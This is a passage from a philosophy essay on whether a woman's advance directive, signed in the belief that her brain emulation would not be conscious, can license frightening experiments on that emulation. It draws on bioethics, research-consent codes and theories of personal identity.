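Pattinson describes a patient who has changed much more. Evan, a lifelong vegan with a heart condition, refuses in advance any replacement valve from an animal. A brain injury then causes apparently permanent memory loss. The patient now identifies as a woman, Eve, who eats meat and exercises a lot. She chooses an animal valve because a mechanical one would limit her exercise, and her doctors consider her competent to decide. Her choice prevails under English law because the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives effect to advance refusals only when the patient lacks capacity, so nobody has to settle whether she and Evan are the same person. The emulation would resemble Ines much more than Eve resembles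 Evan, and it could explain why it had changed its mind.

A supporter of IIT may reply that the emulation only seems to have capacity, because nobody in the machine understands anything. But then there is no later self for Ines to govern, and she has to rely on the claim that no one else is there. If the emulation has moral claims, either because IIT is wrong about the machine or because moral status does not require experience, it can also make its own decisions. Precedent autonomy therefore gives Ines's directive no extra support as long as the emulation is working properly.

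### When the emulation cannot decide

Ines's earlier wishes have more authority if a run is damaged. Suppose an error in the scan leaves it unable to form new memories, so that it forgets each question before it can answer. It would probably fail a test of capacity, and whoever was responsible for it would have good reason to consult her directive. If she had written that she wanted badly damaged runs deleted, the case would be quite close to Margo's.

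Experiments are harder to justify. Margo's directive allows her to die of an illness, and letting researchers frighten her would go much further. Dworkin held that patients without autonomy keep a right to have others act in their best interests. He counted critical interests among these, so he might have accepted some discomfort for the sake of epilepsy research. Jaworska argues in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the most vital interests of a patient who is no longer a person can outweigh even fairly serious interests of the person she used to be. If so, a damaged run's interest in not being terrified could easily outweigh Ines's interest in the research.

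The same entry describes two views that imply very different treatment of a damaged run. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that someone who becomes a nonperson keeps "something like a property right" over what remains, even if it is no longer the same individual. Ines could claim this right over a run that had lost the capacities of a person, although the entry notes that extending it to conscious beings is controversial. Seana Shiffrin thinks that anyone who can still make choices and have preferences has a will that others should protect. On her view, a run that could object would rarely be too damaged for its objection to count.

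It also matters who caused the damage. If a healthy run refuses an experiment and the laboratory then disables its memory, the laboratory can't use the run's lost capacity as a reason to follow Ines's directive. Dworkin gave authority to earlier wishes only if the person had not changed their mind while still competent, and this run changed its mind when it refused.

Some confusion would be temporary. A run might start up disoriented and be lucid an hour later, in which case the laboratory should wait and ask it. Even if the fault lasted, technicians could pause the run, keep a copy of its state and look for a repair. Margo's doctors can't do this if she has pneumonia, so Dworkin's remark that both choices are irrevocable applies to her, but a laboratory can often postpone both choices.

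The directive has its clearest role before the first run, when only Ines has expressed any wishes. It is then the natural guide to who may keep the scan, whether anyone may start it and when to destroy it. A paused run is different because it may already have made a decision. Dworkin notes that a patient who objects to a treatment and then falls asleep still objects to it. Likewise, if a run refuses an experiment on Friday and the laboratory pauses it for the weekend, it still refuses on Monday.

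A laboratory might try to avoid the problem by keeping its runs very short, since Dworkin described the capacity for autonomy as the ability to give structure to a continuing life, and a four-minute run has hardly any life to structure. But the Jehovah's Witness may have had only minutes left when he begged for blood, and Dworkin still thought his plea counted. The run would also start with decades of Ines's memories and values, and its life would be short only because the laboratory had decided to end it.

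### The gamble before the scan

Another argument for letting Ines decide is that she may be the one who suffers if she decides badly. Adults are allowed to take serious risks with their own lives, as test pilots do. If Ines might later be the emulation, she accepts a risk to herself by signing the directive, rather than imposing one on a stranger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* observes that many people think it acceptable to maximise the good within one life but wrong to do so across several, because different people are separate. For example, Ines may have a painful operation so that she will walk better next year, but she may not put her neighbour through one to improve her own walking.

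The argument works only if the emulation is Ines, or at least someone she could turn out to be, and theories of personal identity disagree about whether it is. Even if it is, the argument has a problem if the scan leaves her alive. Parfit (1987) imagined a scanner that makes a replica of him without destroying his body. While the two are talking, he learns that he is about to die, and the replica tells him not to be concerned, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit asks whether he would still have reason for concern. After a non-destructive scan, the biological Ines would be the one offering reassurance. She could tell the emulation that its ordeal would help people with epilepsy, but she would not go through the ordeal herself.

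The scan produces an emulation and leaves the original woman alive, and both remember signing the directive. Nothing about this is random, though before the scan she might have said that she had an even chance of finding herself as either of them. Whatever that chance meant, it no longer exists for the woman once she wakes after the scan. If she then signed an identical directive, she would be risking nothing herself. The earlier risk could therefore support only a directive that she signed before the scan, and it would give her no authority to approve further experiments afterwards.

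The gamble is stranger when the emulation can be copied. Suppose Ines thinks she is equally likely to become each person who will remember signing. If she survives the scan and the laboratory starts one run and hurts it, she has a one-in-two chance of being the one in pain. If the laboratory starts another 999 runs and treats them all well, her chance falls to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. By this reckoning Ines has taken a much smaller risk, even though the run in pain is no better off.

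A defender could reply that every lottery has losers, and that people may fairly draw straws for a dangerous job. But people who draw straws can count them first, while Ines could not know the odds because her directive allows any number of runs. The losing run would also get nothing in return. If Ines has the operation, she suffers the pain but also enjoys being able to walk, whereas a run that the laboratory hurts and then deletes never becomes one of the comfortable runs.

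The argument also fits badly with Ines's reason for signing. A more confident volunteer might be certain that IIT is right and that no digital emulation could feel as she does. She would see no chance of waking as the emulation, so she would not think she was gambling. Similarly, someone who climbs into a cockpit believing it is a flight simulator has not accepted the risk of a crash, even if the aircraft is real. The argument therefore supports a frightened functionalist's directive more than hers, even if the two sign the same form.

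Ines is less certain. On the illustrative figures for an ordinary server, she thinks there is a 0.115 probability that the emulation feels much as she would. If the scan is non-destructive, the emulation is run only once, and she has an even chance of being that run, her own risk is about 0.06, or one in seventeen. She could reasonably accept a risk of that size for something she cared about. But when she signed, she was thinking only about what would follow if IIT was right. The laboratory could tell her the figure and ask whether she still wanted to allow frightening experiments. If she then withdrew her permission, it would be hard to argue that she had accepted the risk all along.

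Even a volunteer who understood and accepted the risk would keep the right to stop. A test pilot who agrees to fly a dangerous aircraft can still turn back when the engine starts to shake. The gamble requires the emulation to be Ines, and in that case its request that the laboratory stop is her own request. If the emulation is someone else, Ines was risking another person's life.

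## The view that the emulation must consent for itself

People have already signed consent forms for software minds that they accept would be someone else. Terasem is a family of organisations that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt founded with her wife Bina, and it publishes the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. It invites the public to store photographs, writings and answers to personality questionnaires on two websites, LifeNaut and CyBeRev. LifeNaut also lets people train a chatbot to talk as they do. Terasem doesn't scan brains, but it hopes that future software will turn the records into a conscious likeness of the person who left them.

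Rothblatt analysed participants' consent in a 2012 paper, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*, when each site had about 500 participants. The CyBeRev form asks them whether they consent to revival as a "cyber consciousness", and whether they would also accept a later transfer into a biological or nanotechnological body. Participants also agreed that any resulting minds would be independent persons, whereas Ines signed her directive expecting that her emulation would not be a person.

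Rothblatt concluded that a participant's prior consent is no longer enough once the software mind is competent and distinct from the participant. A competent mind can understand what the researchers plan to do and decide for itself, so they have no reason to rely on anyone else's answer. If the mind is also distinct, the consent form records one person's permission for experiments on another. Her main remedy was to ask the mind itself, and to keep asking as the research goes on. She also wanted an independent agent to act for it, an ethics committee to approve the work, and safekeeping for any mind that refuses.

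The argument would apply to Ines's emulation much sooner than to a mind assembled from diaries. A diary-based mind might become competent gradually, over many versions of the software, but a working emulation would be competent as soon as it was properly awake. On Rothblatt's reasoning, if the emulation counts as distinct from Ines, her directive could stop applying within minutes. The emulation would remember signing it, which a Terasem mind might not, but remembering that it agreed is different from agreeing now. Someone who volunteered for a drug trial in March, for example, still remembers volunteering when she asks to leave it in June.

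Researchers might not learn much from the emulation's first answer. One respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, points out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still express enthusiasm. Ines's emulation would probably say yes on its first morning, for Ines's own reasons. Researchers would learn more from its answer after three days of experiments, so it matters that Rothblatt wanted them to keep asking.

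A laboratory might try to reuse one run's consent by saving the run just after it agreed and starting every later experiment from that state. Each new run would then remember having agreed a moment ago. This is awkward for the view, because if remembering Ines's signature doesn't count as consent, it is not obvious why remembering another run's answer should. A defender can reply that the saved run at least knew that it was an emulation and which experiment was coming. Even so, each new run could change its mind, and the researchers would have to give it the chance before they began.

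### The rules for research on people

Rothblatt's argument relies on principles that already govern medical research. American judges at Nuremberg set out *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Its first principle is that the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, enough knowledge to make an enlightened decision, and freedom to choose without force, deceit or overreaching. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent. A technician therefore could not rely only on a form that Ines signed years earlier.

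The Nuremberg Code's ninth principle lets the subject end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. The fourth requires researchers to avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering, with no exception for subjects who agreed to suffer.

The right to leave is broader in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the latest revision of principles that doctors first adopted in 1964. Participants who can consent may withdraw at any time "without reprisal", whether or not they have reached their limit. Rothblatt used the earlier *Declaration of Helsinki* (2008), which has the same rule but is addressed mainly to physicians and only encourages other researchers to follow its principles. The 2024 version states more firmly that everyone involved in medical research should uphold them. That would matter in an emulation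 laboratory, where most of the staff might be software engineers.

Neither document was written with emulations in mind, but *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) suggests that the declaration would arguably cover research on an emulation, because it applies to identifiable human data. That might not help the emulation, since when researchers store and reuse someone's data, the declaration generally has them seek consent from the person it came from. If the emulation is data, that person is Ines, who has signed, but if it is a participant, the researchers need its own agreement. It is at least odd to classify an emulation with blood samples and medical records, the usual examples of identifiable material and data, because an emulation could tell a researcher to stop.

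Someone who accepts IIT will say that it is just as odd to seek consent from a server. But Anders Sandberg, an early researcher on brain emulation, argues in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that it is better to assume that emulations have feelings and deserve rights, even if people doubt it. Asking for consent would take the laboratory very little effort. A supporter of IIT can fairly object that respecting a refusal could end the whole project when there may be nobody to protect. However, Ines's own illustrative figures imply a nearly three in ten chance that the emulation has claims, and researchers would not ordinarily proceed despite a refusal at those odds.

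A similar problem already arises with brain implants. A volunteer may agree before the operation that surgeons will later remove the device. *Consent in flux* describes a "diachronic consent problem", meaning one that arises between earlier and later stages of a person's life. The volunteer cannot know beforehand what living with the implant will be like, the implant then changes her sense of herself, and removing it harms her in a way she could not have fully appreciated when she agreed. The paper doesn't claim that every medical experience that changes someone cancels their earlier consent. But if there is reason to ask the volunteer again when she is still the same woman, there is at least as much reason to ask an emulation, since the person who consented may be dead and the emulation may be someone else.

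### A vulnerability the emulation did not choose

Even a laboratory that always asked for the emulation's consent would have enormous power over it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation needs a computer to run on, so it meets all three conditions if one laboratory owns the only computer available to it and may switch that computer off at will. It would be less vulnerable if several independent organisations could run it, or if the law restricted what the owner could do.

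Adults often accept vulnerability, for instance when they fall in love or get on a plane. Chomanski sees two differences between these cases and an emulation's vulnerability. The emulation depends on others for its survival, perhaps for as long as it exists, whereas people can generally survive without their friends. It also could not accept or reject this dependence before it was created, whereas people choose their friends and choose to fly. Very small children are a closer comparison, but they grow out of their dependence, while the emulation would have an adult's mind throughout.

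Someone who thinks the emulation is Ines could reply that, like the test pilot, she consented for herself. Even then, she could withdraw her consent, just as the pilot could turn back.

Chomanski does not conclude from the lack of consent that making emulations is always wrong. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar, the man receiving the offer, alter the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Balthasar can permissibly accept if everyone in his world reliably does what justice requires, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. The child cannot consent in either world, so whether accepting is permissible depends on how people are likely to use the device.

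Real people fall somewhere in between, which is why Chomanski thinks the question is mainly about institutions. He is pessimistic about the obvious ones. Special interests might capture a licensing system. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. This counts against relying too heavily on Rothblatt's committee, although it doesn't show that the emulation would be better off without one.

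He prefers to solve this through competition. Emulations could earn money and pay firms to protect them, changing firms if the service was poor, or they could choose their citizenship and pay taxes to a different government. That might suit an emulation with a paid job, but it would do little for a run under Ines's directive. The laboratory could pause the run before the emulation had hired a firm, or restart it every evening from a state in which the emulation had not yet thought of leaving.

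### A contract somebody else signed

Feygin and colleagues are mainly concerned with choosing the first person to upload. They propose that candidates live alongside the research team, so that anyone with doubts can drop out in time. Otherwise, they worry, a donor might regret the decision and be unable to undo it because ethical rules forbid turning the emulation off. They also ask whether donors could retract their uploaded information once the emulation functions as a separate individual. If the emulation must consent for itself, the answer is presumably no. Suppose Ines survives the scan, changes her mind and wants every run deleted. She can withdraw her own permission for further experiments, but her regret would not entitle the laboratory to delete a run that wanted to continue.

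At the end of their paper, they imagine an emulation that no longer sees the point of its project and stops working. They ask, without answering, whether terminating it would be ethical and whether it would be legally responsible for fulfilling a contract it "had no part in signing".

In company law, if a founder signs a lease before her company exists, she may be bound by it, but the company normally is not until it takes on the obligation itself. By analogy, Ines might have to repay the laboratory, but the emulation would owe the laboratory nothing until it had agreed to something. The analogy, like Feygin and colleagues' phrase, assumes that Ines and the emulation are different people. The emulation might not accept that assumption, since it would remember signing.

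Even if the contract bound the emulation, the laboratory would gain little. Courts are generally reluctant to force people to perform personal services, and usually award damages instead. An engineer who walks out halfway through a five-year contract may have to pay for the disruption, but her employer can't confine her, let alone kill her. So if the emulation has a person's claims, it would not lose its claim to life by breaking the contract, whether it or the scanned person signed.

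### Nobody can consent to being created

The view seems to rule out too much. If researchers need the emulation's consent for everything that affects it, they can never start it, because there is no emulation to ask before the first run. By the same reasoning, it would always be wrong to have a child. A few philosophers come close to accepting that conclusion, including David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. But most people don't think their parents wronged them by having them without their consent.

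In an earlier essay, *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Rothblatt argued that nobody can have a right to decide whether to be born, because they would have to make the decision before they existed. This seems right, and it suggests a more modest version of the view, in which researchers do not need the emulation's consent to create it but do need its consent for what they do to it once it can answer.

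A laboratory could still try to exploit the exception by arguing that it would never have started the run except to do a frightening experiment on it, so the run has no grounds for complaint. The same argument would allow a couple to send their daughter down a mine at the age of six if they would not have had her otherwise. She may be glad to be alive, but her parents still may not send her down the mine. Once she exists, they can choose not to. The laboratory can likewise start the run and then not do the experiment.

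The two steps are harder to separate if the laboratory alters the scan first. Suppose researchers want to study how epileptic seizures begin to subside, so they edit the scan to make the emulation wake in the middle of one. They would have no chance to ask this run for consent beforehand. Someone else has to decide for it, so the modest version of the view needs an account of who that is and what they may allow.

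### What a guardian may allow

A parent can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn baby. Rothblatt's essay extends this to software minds, with an ethics committee or another guardian in the parent's place. Whoever consents must have the patient's best interests in mind, not mainly the success of the experiment.

The condition follows from the reason guardians have authority. If Ines enters a risky trial, she is using a power over her own body and will bear the result herself. If a mother enters her baby in the same trial, the baby will bear the result and can neither agree nor object. Other people accept the mother's decision only because somebody has to look after the baby, so her authority doesn't extend to decisions that look after the baby badly. Parents may still burden a child for the benefit of others, but only in small ways, such as taking the child through the rain to a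 brother's football match.

*The Nuremberg Code* makes no provision for guardians, so read literally it would rule out all research on babies. The World Medical Association allows a legally authorised representative to consent for people who cannot, but only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. Researchers must also seek the person's own agreement, known as assent, if they are able to give it, and should respect their dissent. An emulation too confused to pass a test of capacity might therefore still be able to dissent.

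The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki makes an exception to its consent requirement for people such as unconscious patients, whose position resembles that of an emulation that has not yet started. Rothblatt's 2012 paper quotes from the 2008 version of this exception, under which an ethics committee can approve research without anyone's consent, but leaves out most of its limits. The patients' condition must be a necessary characteristic of the group under study, no representative may be available, and the research must be impossible to delay. An emulation project would struggle to meet the last two conditions, because the laboratory could appoint a representative beforehand and a stored scan can wait for years. Under the 2008 text, researchers should also seek consent to remain in the study as soon as possible, and the 2024 revision makes this mandatory. If an emulation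 resembles a patient who is about to wake up, the laboratory must ask for its consent soon after it starts running.

Ines would be a poor guardian because she wants the epilepsy research to succeed, which is the motive that Rothblatt's essay warns against. The laboratory has an even clearer conflict of interest. The guardian would have to be an independent agent, who could not approve the seizure experiment on these terms because the emulation could expect no benefit and the burden on it would be far from minimal.

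It is less clear whether such an agent could approve even an ordinary first run. Sandberg warns in Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, so the risk would not be minimal. The agent would have to show that the run was likely to benefit the emulation, and the only benefit may be existence. That test would allow almost any tolerable life if existence counts as a benefit, and no first run if it doesn't. The agent could more usefully compare different ways of starting the emulation. It could insist that the laboratory test its methods on animals first, prepare comfortable surroundings and have someone ready to explain what has happened, and it could refuse permission if a safer start was possible.

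Rothblatt's essay suggests introducing consciousness gradually, by connecting a small part of a mind for a short time and proceeding only if it shows no pain or fear, much as drug companies begin with a very small dose. This might work for software built in separate modules. An emulation's memories, feelings and reasoning are already connected, so a laboratory could keep the first run short but could not easily limit it to part of the mind, and disconnecting the parts might itself be an injury.

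The guardian would usually be in charge only briefly, because Ines's emulation could take over as soon as it was lucid, whereas parents decide for a child for many years. If the emulation then refused to take part, Rothblatt's remedy of safekeeping would mean pausing it, perhaps forever. A participant who can expect to be switched off for saying no is not free to refuse "without reprisal". Sandberg asks in Gizmodo when anyone should switch off an emulation, or whether people would store it indefinitely. Unless the emulation agreed to be stored, the laboratory would have to keep it running in decent conditions, without experiments, and pay for this with no obvious end date. A laboratory that accepted this duty would have a strong reason not to start forty runs at once.

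## Whether the emulation is the person who signed

Unlike Rothblatt's volunteers, Ines did not say whether any resulting mind would be someone else. If the emulation does turn out to have a mind, it may be Ines at a later stage of her life, in which case she signed for herself, or it may be a new person who has her memory of signing.

Writers on advance directives usually discuss this problem in relation to dementia, which takes away much of a patient's psychology but leaves her body. A scan does the reverse, because the new emulation has Ines's memories, opinions and habits but not her body. Some arguments that support Margo's directive therefore count against Ines's.

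### What makes someone the same person

On a psychological account of identity, a later person is Ines if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect that person to her. At forty, Ines need not remember being six, as long as she remembers being thirty, at thirty remembered being twenty, and so on. An emulation made by a destructive scan has these connections, so on this account Ines would survive the scan as the emulation. Some philosophers also require that a living brain carry the connections, in which case the emulation would not be Ines.

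Copies are a problem for the psychological account. If two runs were both Ines, they would be the same person as each other, even though one might be calm while the other was arguing with a technician. Many defenders of the account therefore hold that psychological continuity preserves identity only if it does not branch. On a strict version, if the laboratory starts two runs at once, neither is Ines. On a looser version, the closest successor is Ines, so if the scan leaves the biological woman alive, she is Ines and the emulation is someone new. On both versions, whether a run is Ines can depend on what other successors exist.

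A biological account avoids this problem. It holds that people are human animals, who last as long as the organism stays alive. On this view, a destructive scan kills Ines, a non-destructive one doesn't, and no emulation is her, however many the laboratory starts. So her directive could not be consent to something that will happen to her as an emulation.

Parfit imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up remembering his life. They could not both be him, and nothing would favour one over the other, so he thought that neither would be him. But he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted, and it is hard to see why the success of the second transplant should be as bad as death. He concluded that his relation to each person would still contain what matters in survival. If he is right, Ines has reason to care about every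 run roughly as she cares about her own future, whether or not she survives the scan.

That is a reason for Ines to be careful about the word "experiment", but it doesn't give her authority over the runs. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit suggested that seriously harming one's future self can be morally wrong, much as harming another person is. Someone who agrees with him about survival could therefore give Ines less freedom to sign away an emulation's comfort.

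Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, who write in favour of uploading, defend a view called branching identity, which holds that one person can continue as several. Each is equally her continuation, but they are distinct from one another after they split. On this view, the biological Ines and her forty emulations all signed the directive, because they share the past in which she signed it. They have since split, so none of them can now decide for another. If the seventh emulation withdraws, it withdraws only for itself, and the biological Ines cannot overrule it.

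These accounts may not be the only possibilities. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that even a conscious emulation need not be the person whose brain was scanned. He accepts that Parfit may be right that there is currently no good reason to look beyond psychological continuity, but he draws an analogy with fatherhood. Before genetics, when a woman had had several recent partners, people could reasonably have thought that being the father was just a matter of accepting the role. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many societies treat as important. A future science of consciousness might similarly persuade people that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on a standard computer is not the same person as the brain's owner. Kent doesn't predict this, but the possibility means that Ines's directive depends on unsettled questions about identity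 as well as consciousness.

### What people believe about uploading

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports the results of a questionnaire that 22 of 46 invited people answered between April and June 2025. It asked them whether the best possible emulation of themselves would be revival and allow their experience to continue. Those with no interest in being preserved answered for someone they knew who had signed up. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would and three leaned that way, together 73 percent. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, one leaned against, and one was unsure.

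The respondents were a small group with a professional interest in revival, and the organisers found them through a conference and their own contacts. The question also combined identity with consciousness, so a respondent who thought the emulation would be a conscious stranger would have given the same answer as one who thought it would feel nothing. Because the question allowed for neuromorphic hardware, a supporter of IIT could have said yes without believing that an emulation on an ordinary server would be conscious.

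The questionnaire had no question about deleting one of several branches, but the report on it describes a disagreement on the subject among advocates of emulation. Cerullo and Wiley hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that terminating one would be a death. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth has argued that identity consists mainly in memories, which might make it permissible in some contexts to create and delete branches as long as the memories persist.

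People outside the field are more doubtful. In an earlier survey of cryonicists, about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In their 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers about a teletransporter, which in the usual story destroys a traveller's body and builds a replica elsewhere. *Practitioner forecasts* reports that 40.1 percent considered it death, 35.2 percent considered it survival, 10.1 percent were undecided and 7.5 percent thought there was no fact of the matter. The survey also asked about mind uploading, which it described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Roughly 54 percent chose death and 28 percent survival. Doubts about whether a computer can be conscious may explain some of the difference.

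Ines's emulation would share her views on personal identity, at least at first. If she believes that she cannot outlive her body, the emulation will probably conclude that it is not Ines. It would then be odd for the laboratory to reply that the emulation had already consented.

### The dilemma

If an emulation has moral claims, is competent to make decisions, and refuses an experiment, the laboratory may not have to settle whether the emulation is the person who signed.

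1. The emulation is either Ines or someone else.
2. If it is Ines, then Ines is now refusing, and her present competent refusal replaces her earlier consent.
3. If it is someone else, Ines had no authority to waive its claims.
4. So, in either case, her directive does not license the experiment.

The second step applies the rule that Dworkin accepted for the Jehovah's Witness in his example, and the third relies on the principle that Ines cannot consent to her neighbour's surgery. Pattinson argues similarly that Eve's choice of heart valve has an even stronger claim to priority if Evan was a different person who once inhabited her body.

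Someone who agrees with Parfit might reject the first step, because whether the emulation is Ines may be indeterminate or may not matter. This doesn't help the laboratory much. If the emulation is connected to Ines closely enough for her signature to count as its own, it is hard to see why its refusal should not count as hers. To escape the dilemma, a defender of the directive needs a connection through which the emulation inherits her permission but not her power to withdraw it.

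Pattinson observes that if people became someone else overnight, they would escape responsibility for what they did yesterday, but they would also lose their achievements, relationships and claims. So if a laboratory picks the answer that suits it and tells the emulation that the signature binds it because it is Ines, the laboratory should expect the emulation to ask for Ines's savings and to use her right to change her mind.

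The dilemma concerns only refusal. The table below sets out the other cases, on the assumptions that the directive is unconditional and clearly covers the act, and that only a being with experience has claims or can really refuse. "Silent" means that nobody has yet been able to get an answer from the run.

| | Assents | Refuses | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has experience, is Ines** | Her present consent licenses the act, and the directive is a record of her earlier view | She has revoked the directive | The directive licenses the act until someone can ask her |
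| **Has experience, is someone else** | Its own consent licenses the act, and the directive covers only Ines's data and likeness | The directive does not license the act | A guardian decides, and the directive covers only Ines's data and likeness |
| **No experience, is Ines** | The directive licenses the act, as for a patient who will never wake | The same, because nobody has refused | The same |
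| **No experience, is not Ines** | The directive licenses the act, as for donated tissue | The same, because nobody has refused | The same |

Someone could hold without contradiction that an emulation with no experience is Ines, if they think memories count towards identity when they function in the right way, whether or not they feel like anything. For anyone who thinks that plans and promises can give claims to an unconscious emulation, the top two rows also apply to that emulation.

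A technician can tell which column applies but not which row. If the run refuses, Ines's opinion about identity makes no difference to the risk of wronging it. On her illustrative figures, the probability that the emulation has claims is 0.29, and the directive does not waive them whether or not the emulation is her. If the run is silent, identity does matter. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the emulation is her, independently of whether it has claims. The probability that it has claims she could not waive is then about 0.15. The laboratory could not keep the risk at 0.15 by declining to ask, however, because a lucid run can answer as soon as somebody speaks to it.

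### Buchanan and DeGrazia on the someone-else problem

The dilemma's third step resembles an objection that Dresser raised against directives in dementia. If the disease leaves a new person in Margo's body, following Margo's instructions lets one person decide another's fate. *Descendants and Advance Directives* notes that the philosopher Allen Buchanan called this "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem".

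Buchanan agrees that nobody may control another person in this way. But in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988), he argues that permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia do not produce another person, because they destroy some of the preconditions for being a person at all. In these cases, doctors do not have to choose between the former patient's wishes and a new person's life. This is why he and Dan Brock could give the former patient something like a property right over what remains.

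Ines could claim that right only if her emulation was not a person. According to Pattinson, Buchanan lists three popular criteria for personhood: conceiving of oneself as conscious over time, appreciating reasons for and against acting, and carrying out purposeful sequences of actions. A good emulation would certainly behave as if it met all three. A supporter of IIT can deny that it meets the first, but then the property right adds little to the view that the emulation is not conscious.

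Buchanan and Brock also pointed out a problem with saying too readily that one person has replaced another. *Authority without identity* (Persad, 2018) quotes them as saying that "new persons" would "spring full-blown into the world" without being anyone's son, daughter, husband or wife. These new persons would have no money and no family responsible for them. Buchanan and Brock meant this as a reason for caution about dementia. If an emulation of Ines is not Ines, the description is true of the emulation, which will need somebody to look after it and pay for its electricity.

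DeGrazia answers the objection by denying that people are essentially persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an individual could then lose the capacities of a person and still exist. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), DeGrazia defends a biological account of identity, on which Margo, who now paints the same picture every day, is the woman who signed the directive because she is the same living animal. This account answers the objection to Margo's directive but supports the objection to Ines's, because an emulation is not the animal that signed.

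Another of DeGrazia's suggestions might seem more useful to Ines. He thinks that a person has more reason to care about a later self if she saw that self as a real stage in her life story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people cannot make a future being's welfare their own concern, in this special sense, just by writing that being into their story. Even without that objection, the suggestion would suit a volunteer who looked forward to waking up in the computer, but Ines thought her story would end before the program started.

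### Persad's defence of directives without identity

The legal scholar Govind Persad offers the best way out of the dilemma. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that dementia has replaced one person with another, but argues that Margo's directive could still have authority because the earlier person keeps rights over the body they have both occupied. He bases these rights on what he calls historical embodiment, meaning that she was the first to live in that body and lived in it for a long time.

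This would explain some common beliefs. A woman who loses all feeling in her leg after a stroke doesn't lose her right to the leg. A kidney donor can choose who gets the kidney, even once it is outside her body, and people can refuse in advance to donate organs after death. Persad also adapts a story by the philosopher John Perry, in which a stroke destroys Mary Frances's brain and a surgeon replaces it with Julia's healthy one. Suppose that Mary Frances had refused in writing to let anyone use her body for a transplant. Persad thinks that she keeps some claim, if only to compensation, even though Julia now lives in the body. If she does, Dresser was wrong to say that an earlier occupant has no more say than a stranger.

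Persad then argues that such a claim can be strong enough to justify switching off life support. He draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, which holds that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. He thinks a pregnant woman's advance refusal of life support should still count after her brain has died, even though the fetus will die too, and that the same reasoning extends to dementia. He admits that it is hard to accept a conclusion that could justify causing the death of a person with full moral status against her will. He also defends the more modest claim that bodily rights support directives that would not kill a person.

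Living in a body for a long time may not be what gives people rights over it. A blind woman acts and senses through her cane, but few would say that decades of use give her the same kind of right over it as over her hand. Customs and laws about the dead, which a society could change, may also influence reactions to Persad's examples. But his main point against Dresser requires only that some right outlasts the person, and many people believe that one does.

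Persad (2019) does not dispute what follows if the later patient is the same person. In *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, he thinks dementia typically leaves identity intact, so a patient who still has enough capacity may be able to overrule her own directive. His argument could therefore undermine only the dilemma's third step.

### From a body to a server

Ines was never embodied in the laboratory's server. If anyone has a history of living in it, the emulation does, and by Persad's reasoning it might gain a claim to the machine as its first occupant, although the laboratory would object that it paid for the machine. Ines's own body is in thin slices after a destructive scan, while after a non-destructive one she still lives in it. In either case the emulation doesn't use her body, unlike a fetus, or the violinist in Thomson's best-known example, who needs another person's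 kidneys to stay alive.

The scan is the closest thing to a body part. It was made from Ines's brain and contains more that is personal to her than a kidney does. It is also information, which the law has not always protected well after death. *Privacy law and the dead* (2026) argues that England and Wales do not sufficiently protect the privacy of the dead, and proposes a right modelled partly on medical confidentiality, which outlasts the patient, and on copyright, which lasts 70 years after an author's death. Such a right could let Ines decide who holds the scan, whether anyone may copy it and when it should be destroyed.

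It would not follow that the person who signed could decide what happens to someone who wakes up when the laboratory runs the emulation. Persad holds that the earlier person has a right over the body, not over the successor, and that this right is at most the one she would have if the body were in a permanent coma. He thinks a directive that let another person have sex with the patient would have no force, because the earlier person may not exploit the successor's presence. A directive that refused to let the body be moved to a different town would, in his view, have more force.

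An equivalent test for a scan is to ask what Ines could allow if nobody ever ran it. She could let researchers store it, copy it, count its synapses or erase it, but not frighten it, because there would be no one to frighten. An experiment on fear needs the emulation to be present in the way Persad rules out, so his argument doesn't support the most troubling permission in her directive.

Most of his examples also concern a right to keep others out, while Ines wants to give others access. Waiving her right over the scan removes the objection that the laboratory is running something of hers without permission, but it doesn't remove the emulation's own objections. Persad says that a later occupant keeps her rights against trespass by everyone except the earlier one, and a laboratory with its own reasons for the experiment could not easily claim that it was only acting for Ines.

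Ines's right also would not cover everything in a run. Persad thinks the earlier person's directive should govern the body's original organs after the successor dies, but not anything the successor has added. A run that has been awake for a month has a month of memories that Ines never had. If she had left instructions to publish the scan, the laboratory could not use them to publish what the run later told a technician in confidence.

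## Whether consent based on a disputed theory is informed

If Ines misunderstood what she was agreeing to, she could fail to consent even to things that are hers to permit. She signed because she accepts a theory that many scientists reject. If the theory is false, it is doubtful that she agreed to what the laboratory will actually do.

### Mistakes about the act and mistakes about its results

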